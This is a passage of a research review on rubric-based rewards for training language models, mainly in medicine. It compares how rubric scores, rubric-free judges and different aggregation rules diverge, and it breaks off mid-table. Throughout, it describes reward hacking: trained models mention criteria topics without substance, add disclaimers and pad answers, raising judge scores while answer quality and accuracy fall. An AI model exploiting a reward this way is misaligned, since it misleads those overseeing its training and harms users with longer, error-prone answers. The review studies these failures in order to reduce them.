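A model in training can change how often the judge makes a mistake. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and the judge credits 90% of the criteria an answer meets and 20% of those it doesn't. An answer that meets four criteria will receive 4.8 credits on average. Meeting two more raises the average to 6.2. Suppose the answer instead mentions the topic of every unmet criterion without saying what the criterion requires, and this raises the rate of wrong credits from 20% to 60%. The average is then 7.2, so training would favour this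 shallow answer over the one that meets six criteria.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) finds, across 58 studies of automatic rewards, that random errors harm training less than errors a model can exploit. In one experiment it describes, a model reached 72.0% on a mathematics test even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In another, on arithmetic, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. Both experiments used a single right-or-wrong check rather than a rubric, but a judgment on one rubric criterion is also a right-or-wrong check.

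A long rubric limits what a model gains from a trick that works on only one criterion, but the errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found can affect many criteria at once. A model that habitually mentions many topics can get credit for loose matches on dozens of criteria, so the errors add up instead of cancelling out. Yang and colleagues also found template-like shortcuts, which they tried to make less effective by randomly leaving criteria out of the reward.

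A judge can also have to read a lot to answer a short question. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tests judges on single criteria for work by AI agents. The coding logs the judges must read average 49,400 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel.

Splitting the criteria further would remove some of the errors. A developer could split "recommends 150 mEq over four hours" into one criterion for the dose and another for the time. In the data of Mahmoud and colleagues, at most about 53% of the wrong credits look fixable this way. In 36%, the judge accepted part of a compound criterion, and in another 17%, the main claim was present but a required reason or qualification was missing. In the other 47%, the judge read in a claim that the answer never made or accepted a different one, and it could make the same mistake on a criterion with only one requirement.

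## When training raises the rubric score and lowers the overall verdict

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric leaves out something that matters. To look for this in their trained models, Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel of three frontier models compare each one with the untrained base model. The panel made the comparison once with the rubric and once without it, and got opposite results.

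### The same panel with and without the rubric

The clearest case is the medical run with the strong training judge, where judge errors were rarest. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of 500 prompts with the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% without it.

The rubric-free judges saw each pair in both orders. They scored five qualities from 1 to 7 before giving an overall score:

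| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Each of the three judges, taken alone, also preferred the base model, on 68% to 73% of prompts.

The rubric result on a prompt barely predicted the rubric-free result. Among the 432 prompts where both methods produced a clear majority, the rubric-free judges chose the trained model on 18% of those it had won under the rubric and 14% of those it had lost.

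The reversal was milder on HealthBench prompts. Among 718 prompts with a clear winner under both methods, the trained model won 68% when judged with the rubric, but the base model won 57% when judged without it. The overall score fell by only 0.24.

Mahmoud and colleagues also followed all four main runs with GPT-5.4 as the rubric-free judge:

| Run | Growth in answer length | Change in overall score |
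|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak training judge | 4.1 times | −2.26 |
| Medicine, strong training judge | 2.8 times | −0.95 |
| Science, weak training judge | 2.4 times | −1.65 |
| Science, strong training judge | 1.6 times | −0.31 |

The stronger judge made the decline 58% smaller in medicine and 81% smaller in science. Even in the mildest case, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with its base. Length can't fully explain the decline, because answers grew less in the science run with the weaker judge than in the medical run with the stronger judge, yet they lost more often.

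### Presence-based and absence-based criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the make-up of the rubrics is the cause. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical rubrics as presence-based or absence-based. Presence-based criteria reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Absence-based criteria require the answer to be free of a fault, such as a false statement or an invented detail.

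| Criteria | Share of weight | Met by base model | Met by trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All presence-based** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| Specific statements | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All absence-based** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |
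| Things to avoid | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| No factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

A rubric's author can list the facts an answer should contain, but can hardly list every way it might mislead. As a result, faults lower the rubric score only slightly. The trained model's gain on presence-based criteria was worth about 13.4 points out of 100 (14.9 × 0.902). If it had failed every absence-based criterion, it would have lost only 4.4 points compared with the base model (51.6 × 0.086).

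Presence-based criteria can still be substantive. About half of the total weight is on specific statements, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, so some of the gain is probably real medical content. But the largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any answer.

The answers also grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778, with more factual claims and more false ones. Hard prompts tend to have both low rubric scores and many errors, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at eight points in training. Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false was not correlated with the number of criteria met (−0.01). The model seems to have made more errors mostly because it made more claims.

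As Mahmoud and colleagues say, this evidence is correlational. It is also weaker than the coefficients suggest, because any two quantities that rise steadily during training will be correlated, even when each prompt is compared only with itself.

An experiment that changes the reward is more informative. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model on the same medical rubrics but with a different training judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They then had GPT-5.4 compare the results with the base model, using Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric-free prompt.

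| Reward | Rubric coverage | Wins against base model | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Standard rubric score | 35.7% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| More weight on absence-based criteria | 36.4% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Rubric score combined with precision | 32.5% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The two general criteria required every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. Precision applies the same two tests to each sentence. A sentence counts as necessary if it contributes enough to meeting the rubric, and sentences that serve the same criterion share the credit, so repetition earns little. If $P$ is the share of sentences that pass both tests and $R$ is the rubric coverage, the reward is

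$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Training with the standard reward barely changed the average $F_1$, which went from 26.3% to 26.4%, because coverage rose while precision fell from 46.6% to 25.5%.

The results suggest that the main problem was that, under the standard reward, an extra sentence could earn points and would almost never lose any. Shifting weight to absence-based criteria barely helped, but a language model chose the new weights and may have changed them too little. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also found the reversal in medicine, but attributes it to adding up scores on separate criteria.

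The 68% win rate is weaker evidence that the answers improved. The precision reward trains for correctness and economy, which the rubric-free judge also scores, so a model trained with that reward should do well with that judge.

### Did the answers get worse?

The case that they did has three premises:

1. Rubric-free judges prefer the base model's answers.
2. Their preference reflects how good the answers are for the people asking, rather than the judges' own tastes or the wording of their instructions.
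3. No better measure shows an improvement.

The first premise is well supported in medicine. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each set-up only once, but two other teams have since found the same preference with different training judges.

The second is much less certain. The judges did not see the rubric for each question, but their instructions listed five qualities, which worked like a short general rubric. Two of them, conciseness and relevance, penalized padding. The changes in the other three (completeness, correctness and safety) add up to +0.07, which is practically a tie. Whether the trained answers are worse therefore depends largely on how much length and focus should count, which a list without weights doesn't settle.

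Even the correctness score partly reflects length. The instructions gave about 5 points for one or two false claims, 3 for three or four, and 1 for five or more. Suppose 5% of a model's claims are false, however long its answer is. An answer with 20 claims would contain one error and score 5, while an answer with 60 claims would contain three and score 3. The lower score may still be right, since a patient could act on any of the three errors.

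The wording of the judge's prompt can also reverse the overall verdict. Ryu and colleagues tested several models with a second rubric-free prompt. One model, trained on a variant of the precision reward, beat the base model 20.7% of the time under the first prompt and 88.6% under the second. Another model's win rate rose from 14.3% to 65.2%. Both wrote answers nearly three times as long as the base model's. Ryu and colleagues did not include the standard rubric reward in this second test, so it is unclear whether the result for that reward depends on the first prompt.

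Changing the judge can affect the verdict as much. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges compared the same science answers without a rubric. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90.3% of the pairs it decided, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in 1.2%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and DeepSeek seems to have given more weight to the extra content than to the added length.

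The reversal doesn't always appear. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), two judges without a rubric rated rubric-trained models slightly above models trained without the rubric (0.755 against 0.743 in one comparison). The judges' instructions mentioned correctness, completeness and relevance but not conciseness.

Still, length alone doesn't explain the lower verdicts. GPT-5.4 rated Ryu and colleagues' precision-trained model as less concise than the base model (4.49 against 5.58) but better overall (5.20 against 4.94). Some answers from models trained on the standard reward were also bad by almost any measure. Asked whether allergies cause coughing, the medical model gave its advice, signed off as "Qwen", then gave more advice, much of it repeated, and signed off twice more. In a physics problem, a separate model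 trained on science rubrics correctly found that a force did 2π of work around a closed loop, then added a "verification" that wrongly called the force conservative, which would make the work zero. The medical model's answers were much longer on average than those from Mahmoud and colleagues' strong medical run, so the coughing example may exaggerate the problem in that run.

The HealthBench result is the main challenge to the third premise. The medical model trained with the strong judge gained about ten points on HealthBench without training on its criteria, so it had learned to include more of what physicians ask for.

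But HealthBench, like the training rubrics, gives most of its weight to presence-based criteria (76.1%, against 22.5% for absence-based ones). The share of presence-based criteria met rose from 40.6% to 49.3%, while the share for absence-based criteria stayed at about 71%. A longer answer with more errors can therefore still gain points. The result also depends on which of the physicians' criteria are counted. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a large fall on HealthBench's consensus criteria alone.

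The evidence supports only the conclusion that, in medicine, the rubric score rose much more than answer quality did, and that the useful additions came with a lot of extra text and more errors. It is still unclear whether the answers from the strong medical run were worse for readers.

### What human readers preferred

Mahmoud and colleagues did not ask clinicians to compare the trained and untrained answers, and no study published since appears to have done so for a similar model. Two other 2026 studies offer indirect evidence.

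Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubric*, had people compare medical answers from rubric-trained models on 50 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. These are the results for the *EvoRubric* model against two others:

| Quality | Wins–losses, first comparison | Wins–losses, second comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 20%–28% | 36%–46% |
| Factual correctness | 40%–38% | 42%–44% |
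| Conciseness | 54%–10% | 68%–14% |
| Relevance | 58%–12% | 62%–12% |
| Safety | 16%–8% | 16%–16% |
| Overall | 42%–28% | 48%–38% |

People leaned towards the more concise and relevant answers, as the rubric-free judges did. But answers with very large leads on those two qualities had only small leads overall, neither of which is statistically clear with 50 prompts. These readers may have cared less about length than the AI judges did. The comparison also left out the untrained model, so it can't show whether rubric training helped or hurt.

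*Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) found that blinded physicians and AI judges ranked medical systems differently, and suggested that they may favor different qualities.

A fairly cheap direct test would have clinicians compare answers from the base model and the strong medical run without knowing which was which. They would choose the answer the patient should receive and mark any error that could cause harm. If they shared the panel's 78% preference for the base model, about 50 pairs would be enough to detect it. A 60–40 split would take about 200 pairs.

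The test should also include a third version, in which an editor cuts the trained model's answer to the length of the base model's without adding anything. If clinicians prefer this version to both originals, the training taught the model useful content but also led it to obscure that content with extra text. If they still prefer the base model's answer, the content itself has probably become worse.

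### Can an overall verdict check a rubric?

An overall verdict can reveal problems that the rubric doesn't cover. In the strong medical run, the rubric-free comparison exposed the padding and the false claims. Adding more rubric-based judges would not have exposed them, because the training judge and the panel agreed closely when both used the rubric.

It can't show which of the two signals is right, however. Yang and colleagues rule out a fixed bias as the cause of such a divergence, but a penalty for length would grow as the answers got longer. Suppose a judge deducts 0.4 points for every extra 1,000 characters. The strong medical run added about 3,700 characters, which would lower the overall score by about 1.5 points. Even if the content had improved by half a point, the score would still fall by about one point.

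A drop in the overall verdict is a good reason to look for the cause. The scores for separate qualities are more useful here than the overall verdict because they point to things a developer can check directly, such as false claims, repeated passages and length. Repeating the comparison with another prompt and another judge would show how much the result depends on each.

The check also loses its independence if developers train on it. Ryu and colleagues tried this by rewarding a model for answers that a judge preferred overall to the base model's. The trained model beat the base model in 65.4% of GPT-5.4's rubric-free comparisons and kept its answers to about 3,600 characters. However, its rubric coverage reached only 27.5%, compared with 35.7% under the standard reward. A high rubric-free win rate is weaker evidence for that model than for one trained on a rubric, because it was trained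 to win such comparisons.

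## How the rule for combining criteria changes what is learned

Turning criterion judgments into a reward requires a rule for combining them. Suppose the rubric for an urgent medical question has one critical criterion with a weight of 5, such as sending the patient to emergency care, and five minor criteria with a weight of 1 each, such as a reminder to drink water. Under the usual weighted sum, an answer that meets only the critical criterion scores 0.5, and so does an answer that meets only the five minor ones. Points from some criteria can make up for failure on another, which is called compensation.

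Other rules assign different rewards to the same judgments. The third answer in this table meets the critical criterion and two minor ones closely related to it. The grouped rule gives credit for those three criteria only if the answer meets all of them, and for the remaining three only if it meets all of those.

| Rule | Critical criterion only | Five minor criteria only | Critical and two related |
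|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Zero unless the critical criterion holds | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Two all-or-nothing groups | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| All six criteria must hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The grouped rule stops some compensation between criteria, but it oddly ranks the answer without the critical advice above the one that contains only that advice. This happens because the critical criterion adds to the score only when the other two criteria in its group are also met. The strictest rule gives all three answers the same reward, so a model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from them.

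### One checklist under several rules

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests how much the rule for combining criteria matters in training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with long checklists. They varied how the checklist became a reward and kept the prompts and training algorithm the same. Doubao-mini was the training judge, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the results on two measures. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's physician-consensus criteria, which the researchers kept out of training.

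Besides the weighted sum, the ProRubric paper tests implicit aggregation and a version that groups the criteria without changing their wording. ProRubric itself uses a language model to sort the criteria into two to five groups and rewrite each group as a short paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, which names something that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care. The judge passes or fails each group, and a group that passes earns the combined weight of its criteria.

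| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| One implicit score, same checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| Grouped, same wording | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

Training with the weighted sum lowered the model's appropriateness by 28.1 points. Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of that loss, and the implicit score and ProRubric each recovered 38%. All three still left appropriateness far below the untrained model's level. Each trained result is an average of three runs.

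The implicit score did as well as ProRubric without any grouping or rewriting. This also held for the larger Qwen3-8B, whose appropriateness was 62.5 before training and, after training, 29.5 with the weighted sum, 47.6 with the implicit score and 45.8 with ProRubric. Gunjal and colleagues had also found that implicit aggregation worked better than explicit aggregation.

A low appropriateness score can mean that the right advice is present but hard to find. In one test prompt, the user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The model trained on the weighted sum replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria for this case, while the ProRubric model replied with 5,277 and met both. One of the criteria requires that the emergency referral not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care.

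### Length, weights and other explanations

The drop could be due to longer answers rather than compensation. To check, the researchers halved the maximum answer length while keeping the weighted sum. Answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness only reached 27.1. These answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test doesn't show what would happen at the original length. A variant of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group is more informative. Its answers were nearly as long as the weighted sum's, at 11,500 characters, but scored 36.3 on appropriateness. Length therefore can't explain the difference between the rules.

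Reweighting the criteria did not help either. When the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no weight to duplicates and formatting, and penalized needless tests, appropriateness was 25.3. In the example at the start of this section, tripling the critical weight would lower the combined value of the five minor criteria from 0.50 to 0.25, but an answer could still earn the full 0.25 while missing the critical advice.

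They also added a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting point. With the weighted sum, a moderate penalty (0.01) left appropriateness at 27.9 and cut coverage to 27.7. A stronger one (0.04) raised appropriateness to 49.3, but mostly by preventing the model from learning, since coverage was only 1.8 points above the untrained model's.

How much harm remains depends on who grades the answers:

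| Appropriateness according to | Untrained | Weighted sum | Implicit | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 | 36.7 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 | 21.6 | 20.3 |
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 | 77.8 | 75.9 |

All three judges rate the weighted sum worst, but Doubao-lite's scores show almost no harm from the implicit score. Doubao-lite belongs to the same model family as the training judge and may share the weaknesses that training exploited, so the other two judges' scores are better evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with physicians on the consensus criteria was 0.62, slightly below the average physician's 0.65.

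Comparisons without a rubric are less clear. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the weighted sum in 65.7% of the medical pairs it decided, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 93.6%. Against the ProRubric model, DeepSeek preferred the untrained model in only 33.1% of decided pairs, but GPT-5.6-luna still preferred it in 80.2%. The two judges therefore disagree on whether training with ProRubric improved the answers. There is stronger evidence that ProRubric is better than the weighted sum. With both models limited to 2,048 tokens, DeepSeek preferred ProRubric's answers in 83% of decided pairs.

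### What each criterion pays

A short calculation shows how a rule can change which behaviour is worth learning. Suppose a model meets three equally weighted criteria with probabilities $p_1 = 0.9$, $p_2 = 0.9$ and $p_3 = 0.1$, and that these are independent. Under the sum, the expected reward is

$$\frac{p_1 + p_2 + p_3}{3}$$

A small increase in the probability of meeting any one criterion raises the reward by a third as much. This is true for the easy criteria as well as the hard one, so the reward doesn't favor improvement on the hard one.

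If all three criteria must hold together, the expected reward is $p_1p_2p_3$. The rate for each criterion is then the product of the other two probabilities:

$$\text{easy: } 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09 \qquad \text{hard: } 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$$

Meeting the hard criterion now earns nine times as much reward as meeting an easy one. Under this rule, a response gains little from meeting isolated criteria and a lot from meeting the last unmet criterion in a group.

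The drawback is that complete successes are rare. In this example, an answer meets all three criteria 8.1% of the time, so in a group of eight answers there is a 51% chance that all of them fail and the model learns nothing. If all three probabilities were 0.1, that chance would be 99%. The researchers saw this problem when they merged each checklist into a single pass-or-fail item. About two-thirds of the groups then had identical rewards, and coverage was 33.5, versus 35.0 for ProRubric.

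They also tested the incentives directly, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measuring how each reward changed on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Implicit | Grouped, same wording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 | +1.4 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −4.5 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key advice | −0.9 | −1.2 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
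| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, merely naming an item raised the score far more than removing the key advice lowered it. The other rules mostly stopped rewarding this, but removing the key advice did not lower the score much under any of them. For the grouped rules, the calculation suggests this is because a group scores zero once an answer fails any criterion in it, so also removing the key advice can't lower the group's score further. The other rules seem to help mainly by reducing the reward for padding.

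The calculation probably isn't the full explanation. It doesn't apply to the implicit score, which worked equally well, or to the partial-credit variant. It also suggests that ProRubric in particular should lead a model to complete groups that lack only one criterion. The ProRubric model did complete those groups more often than others, but so did the model trained on the weighted sum.

In practice, the groups are also less strict than the formula, because "all must hold" is only an instruction to the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges often accept a compound criterion when only part of it is met, and a ProRubric group can contain many criteria.

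High scores in some groups can still make up for a low score in another. In one training prompt, a person has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The prompt's 32 criteria total 233 points, and ProRubric puts 59 of them in a group on recognizing an emergency. An answer that fails that group can still earn 75% of the reward.

### Science, dialogue and writing

The weighted sum was harmful in only some subjects. The researchers trained separate models for science, dialogue and writing, then had DeepSeek-V4-Pro score answers in these subjects and medicine on the same general criteria. The criteria were whether an answer deals with the main request first, suits the user's situation, leaves out unhelpful material and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. These scores are not comparable with the medical scores above.

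| Subject | Untrained model | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

ProRubric prevented nearly all of the loss in dialogue, and the implicit score did almost as well. In science, the implicit score and grouping without rewriting each recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric, so the rewritten descriptions seem to matter there and the rule alone explains little. DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote those descriptions and graded the answers, which could favour ProRubric. Using another model to write them changed appropriateness in medicine by less than two points, but that doesn't rule out such a bias in science.

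The edit test suggests why the harm was greatest in medicine. Naming an item earned 7.3 points there, 2.4 in dialogue and almost nothing in writing or science. Science criteria tend to require a derivation, so mentioning a term isn't enough. But adding correct, unrequested material earned between 10.8 and 22.7 points in every subject, so even a demanding rubric rewarded longer answers. The researchers do not know why the writing model improved.

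Users sometimes want extra material. On ResearchQA, which tests how fully an answer covers a research topic, the weighted sum scored slightly higher than ProRubric (62.9 against 61.1).

### Counting the cost of length

Another comparison of explicit and implicit aggregation, from November 2026, used a much larger medical model with 31 billion parameters. The model's developers trained it with each method for 200 steps, then tested it on HealthBench Hard and on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations that physicians wrote while testing a chat assistant for clinicians.

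| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 56.19 | 50.50 |
| HealthBench Hard, adjusted for length | 3.82 | 31.94 |
| HealthBench Professional | 68.30 | 64.07 |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | 44.57 | 53.45 |

Explicit aggregation did better than implicit aggregation on both unadjusted scores and worse on both adjusted ones. The adjustment on HealthBench Hard subtracts 7.84 points for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000, which implies that answers averaged about 8,700 characters with explicit aggregation and 4,400 with implicit.

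That penalty is steep, but the reversal doesn't depend on its exact size. The explicit model gained 5.7 points from about 4,300 extra characters, so any penalty above 1.3 points per 1,000 characters would put the implicit model ahead. On HealthBench Professional, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.9 points, compared with an actual penalty of 2.94.

By the end of training, the explicit model's answers met 89.6% of the positive criteria in the training rubrics, compared with 72.9% for the implicit model. The developers suggest that an overall score stops rising once further details no longer change the judge's assessment, while a sum rises with each additional criterion met.

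This result only partly agrees with *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, in which the implicit score also produced better coverage. The two projects used different models, rubrics and judges, so it is unclear whether implicit aggregation reduces coverage. In both, explicit aggregation led to longer answers, although the difference was small for Qwen3-4B.

### Gates and vetoes

A more direct way to prevent compensation is to withhold the reward when an answer fails something essential. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. *CARE* (2026) does the same when an answer breaks any of its rules against reward hacking.

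Strict rules can do worse than a plain sum, however. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, trained three models with the same judge and rubrics but different ways of combining the scores. These are the average scores on six benchmarks:

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.8 | 50.0 | 54.4 |
| Veto | 40.2 | 53.7 | 61.4 |
| Emphasis on the lowest criterion score | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
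| Sum with equal weights | 43.5 | 58.0 | 65.5 |
| Sum with shifting weights (Focal Reward) | 45.7 | 60.0 | 67.9 |

Focal Reward still sums the criterion scores but moves weight away from criteria that the model's best answers already satisfy. It multiplies each criterion's weight by roughly $(1-P)^2$, where $P$ is how fully those answers satisfy the criterion, from 0 to 1. A criterion with $P = 0.5$ therefore gets 25 times the multiplier of one with $P = 0.9$. Like grouping, this shifts the incentive toward hard criteria, but it still gives credit for partial progress.

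These results don't contradict the medical ones, because the six benchmarks don't include a measure like appropriateness on the physician-consensus criteria. They suggest that a rule meant to stop high scores on some criteria from offsetting low scores on others can discard too much useful information.

Gates also have less effect during training than a ranking of all answers would suggest. *FACES* (2026) compared a weighted sum with a gated reward on a fixed set of candidate answers in emotional-support conversations. Critical failures made up 2.4% of the top quarter of answers when ranked by the sum, and none when ranked by the gated reward. But within the groups that GRPO compares, a critical failure received the largest learning signal 11.1% of the time under the gate, compared with 14.9% under the sum. One likely reason is that the best answer in a weak group can still be bad. *When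 the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) tried a gate on the logic and factual accuracy of each reasoning step in GRPO training and found no measurable effect.

### Credit that depends on another criterion

Some criteria make sense only if another criterion is met. In the bicarbonate rubric, explaining why the first correction is partial is worth 4 points. A weighted sum awards those points even if the answer recommends the full dose, which the explanation doesn't support. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term false credit propagation for rewards or penalties that count even though the condition that justifies them is missing. For example, an answer can lose points for omitting a medical disclaimer even though it gave no medical advice.

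Their method, GEAR, uses a language model to mark these dependencies before training. It then reduces a criterion's score when a condition is in doubt:

$$q_i = p_i \prod_j \big(q_j + (1 - q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the judge's score for criterion $i$, $q_i$ is the adjusted score, and the product runs over the criteria $j$ that criterion $i$ depends on. The factor $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that criterion $i$ keeps if criterion $j$ fails. It is 0.6 if $j$ is a weak prerequisite, 0.2 if it is a strong one, and 0 if criterion $i$ does not apply at all without $j$.

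Suppose a correct dose is a strong prerequisite for the 4-point explanation. If the judge is sure that the dose is wrong, the explanation gets 4 × 0.2, or 0.8 points. If the judge gives the dose a score of 0.5, the explanation gets 4 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 2.4 points. A hard gate would award either all 4 points or none, so a small error in judging the dose could change the reward by 4 points.

Lv and colleagues trained two models on medical, writing and legal tasks. Average scores across the three benchmarks were:

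| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gate | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The hard gate again did worse than the weighted sum. Randomly rearranging the dependencies lowered the medical score to slightly below that of the weighted sum, so the dependencies themselves also mattered. When the researchers kept the weighted sum but wrote each condition into the criterion it affected, the average for the two models rose from 66.5 to 70.2. GEAR averaged 73.3, so this change achieved just over half of GEAR's advantage without a new formula.

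GEAR reduced false credit by 96.5%, but it also removed a lot of legitimate credit. When the judge marked both a criterion and its condition as met, GEAR kept only 27% of the criterion's score. On human-labelled cases, it kept 65%, compared with 23% for the hard gate.

In blind comparisons, people preferred GEAR's answers to those from the weighted sum 72.9% of the time, excluding ties. They judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, not whether the content was correct, and all three benchmarks also score answers against criteria. GEAR therefore seems to make a model better at satisfying a rubric in which some criteria depend on others, but these tests don't show whether it avoids the loss of appropriateness.

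### Equal weights, unequal influence

Training also applies different weights from those written in the rubric. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's reward gain as the judge's average score for answers that meet the criterion minus the average for answers that don't. A criterion's influence on the expected reward is its written weight times this gain.

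With yes-or-no verdicts, the gain is the rate at which the judge credits answers that meet a criterion minus the rate at which it credits answers that don't. If a judge credits 90% of the answers that meet a critical criterion but also 60% of those that don't, the gain is 0.3, so a weight of 5 has a real influence of 1.5. A minor criterion with a weight of 2 and a gain of 0.9 has more influence, 1.8, because the judge checks it more accurately.

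Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain can make rankings less accurate. When Fan and colleagues did this for Mistral-7B's scores, using the correct labels, the share of answer sets ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26%. Rescaling divides by the gain, so it also magnifies random errors on criteria with a small gain. If two criteria have gains of 20 and 4 and both have typical errors of 2 points, the errors become 0.1 and 0.5 after rescaling.

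Uneven gains can help or hurt, depending on which answer meets the criteria that count most. The original scores ranked 99.00% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better answer and 86.44% when it favoured the worse one. Fan and colleagues therefore limited extreme scores instead of equalizing the gains. For each set of answers, their method estimates a typical low score and a typical high score, then changes any score outside that range to the nearer of the two.

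This raised the share of sets ranked entirely correctly from 75.30% to 77.22%. It made a larger difference in training. Mistral-7B's average score on a writing benchmark rose from 43.3 to 52.2, compared with a rise to 45.8 when the researchers used the original scores.

In the ranking tests, the better answer is by definition the one that meets more criteria. The method is therefore a way to make a sum more accurate, and an answer can still make up for failing a critical criterion by meeting minor ones.

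### What no rule recovered in medicine

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, changing the rule recovered less than 40% of the appropriateness lost in the medical answers. In repeated runs with saved checkpoints, the weighted sum lowered appropriateness from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50. ProRubric slowed the decline, with a score of 50.3 at step 50, but its score fell to 35.3 by step 300.

Adding a criterion helped more than changing the rule again. The researchers added a general requirement to every checklist that the response answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose to 34.2 with the weighted sum, 43.1 with ProRubric and 44.1 with the implicit score, and coverage did not fall with the first two. But the new requirement closely resembles the physicians' criteria, so some of the improvement may come from training on something close to the test.

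The requirement also seems to have worked mostly by discouraging padding. The training judge marked it as unmet for 54.0% of the untrained model's answers. Adding rubric terms to the answers raised that share to 81.7%, while deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57.1%.

Combining ProRubric with a KL penalty came closest to the untrained model's appropriateness of 54.1. With a moderate penalty, appropriateness was 48.0 and coverage was 30.5, which kept nearly half of ProRubric's coverage gain. A strong penalty raised appropriateness to 53.6, but coverage fell to 28.4 and the answers were only slightly longer than before training.

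One form of training did exceed the untrained model. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate published answers, each the best of six samples by rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and coverage was about the same as with ProRubric. The rubrics were therefore useful for choosing among finished answers, even though optimizing a model against their weighted sum did harm. Choosing the best of six samples optimizes the rubric score much less strongly than reinforcement learning does, and the quality of the original answers probably also helped. Imitation made some other results worse, including accuracy on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, which fell from 65.2% to 59.5%.

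## Whether splitting judgments into criteria makes oversight more robust

The claim that rubrics are harder to game than a single score depends on five assumptions. Earlier findings bear on each of them:

| Assumption | Evidence so far |
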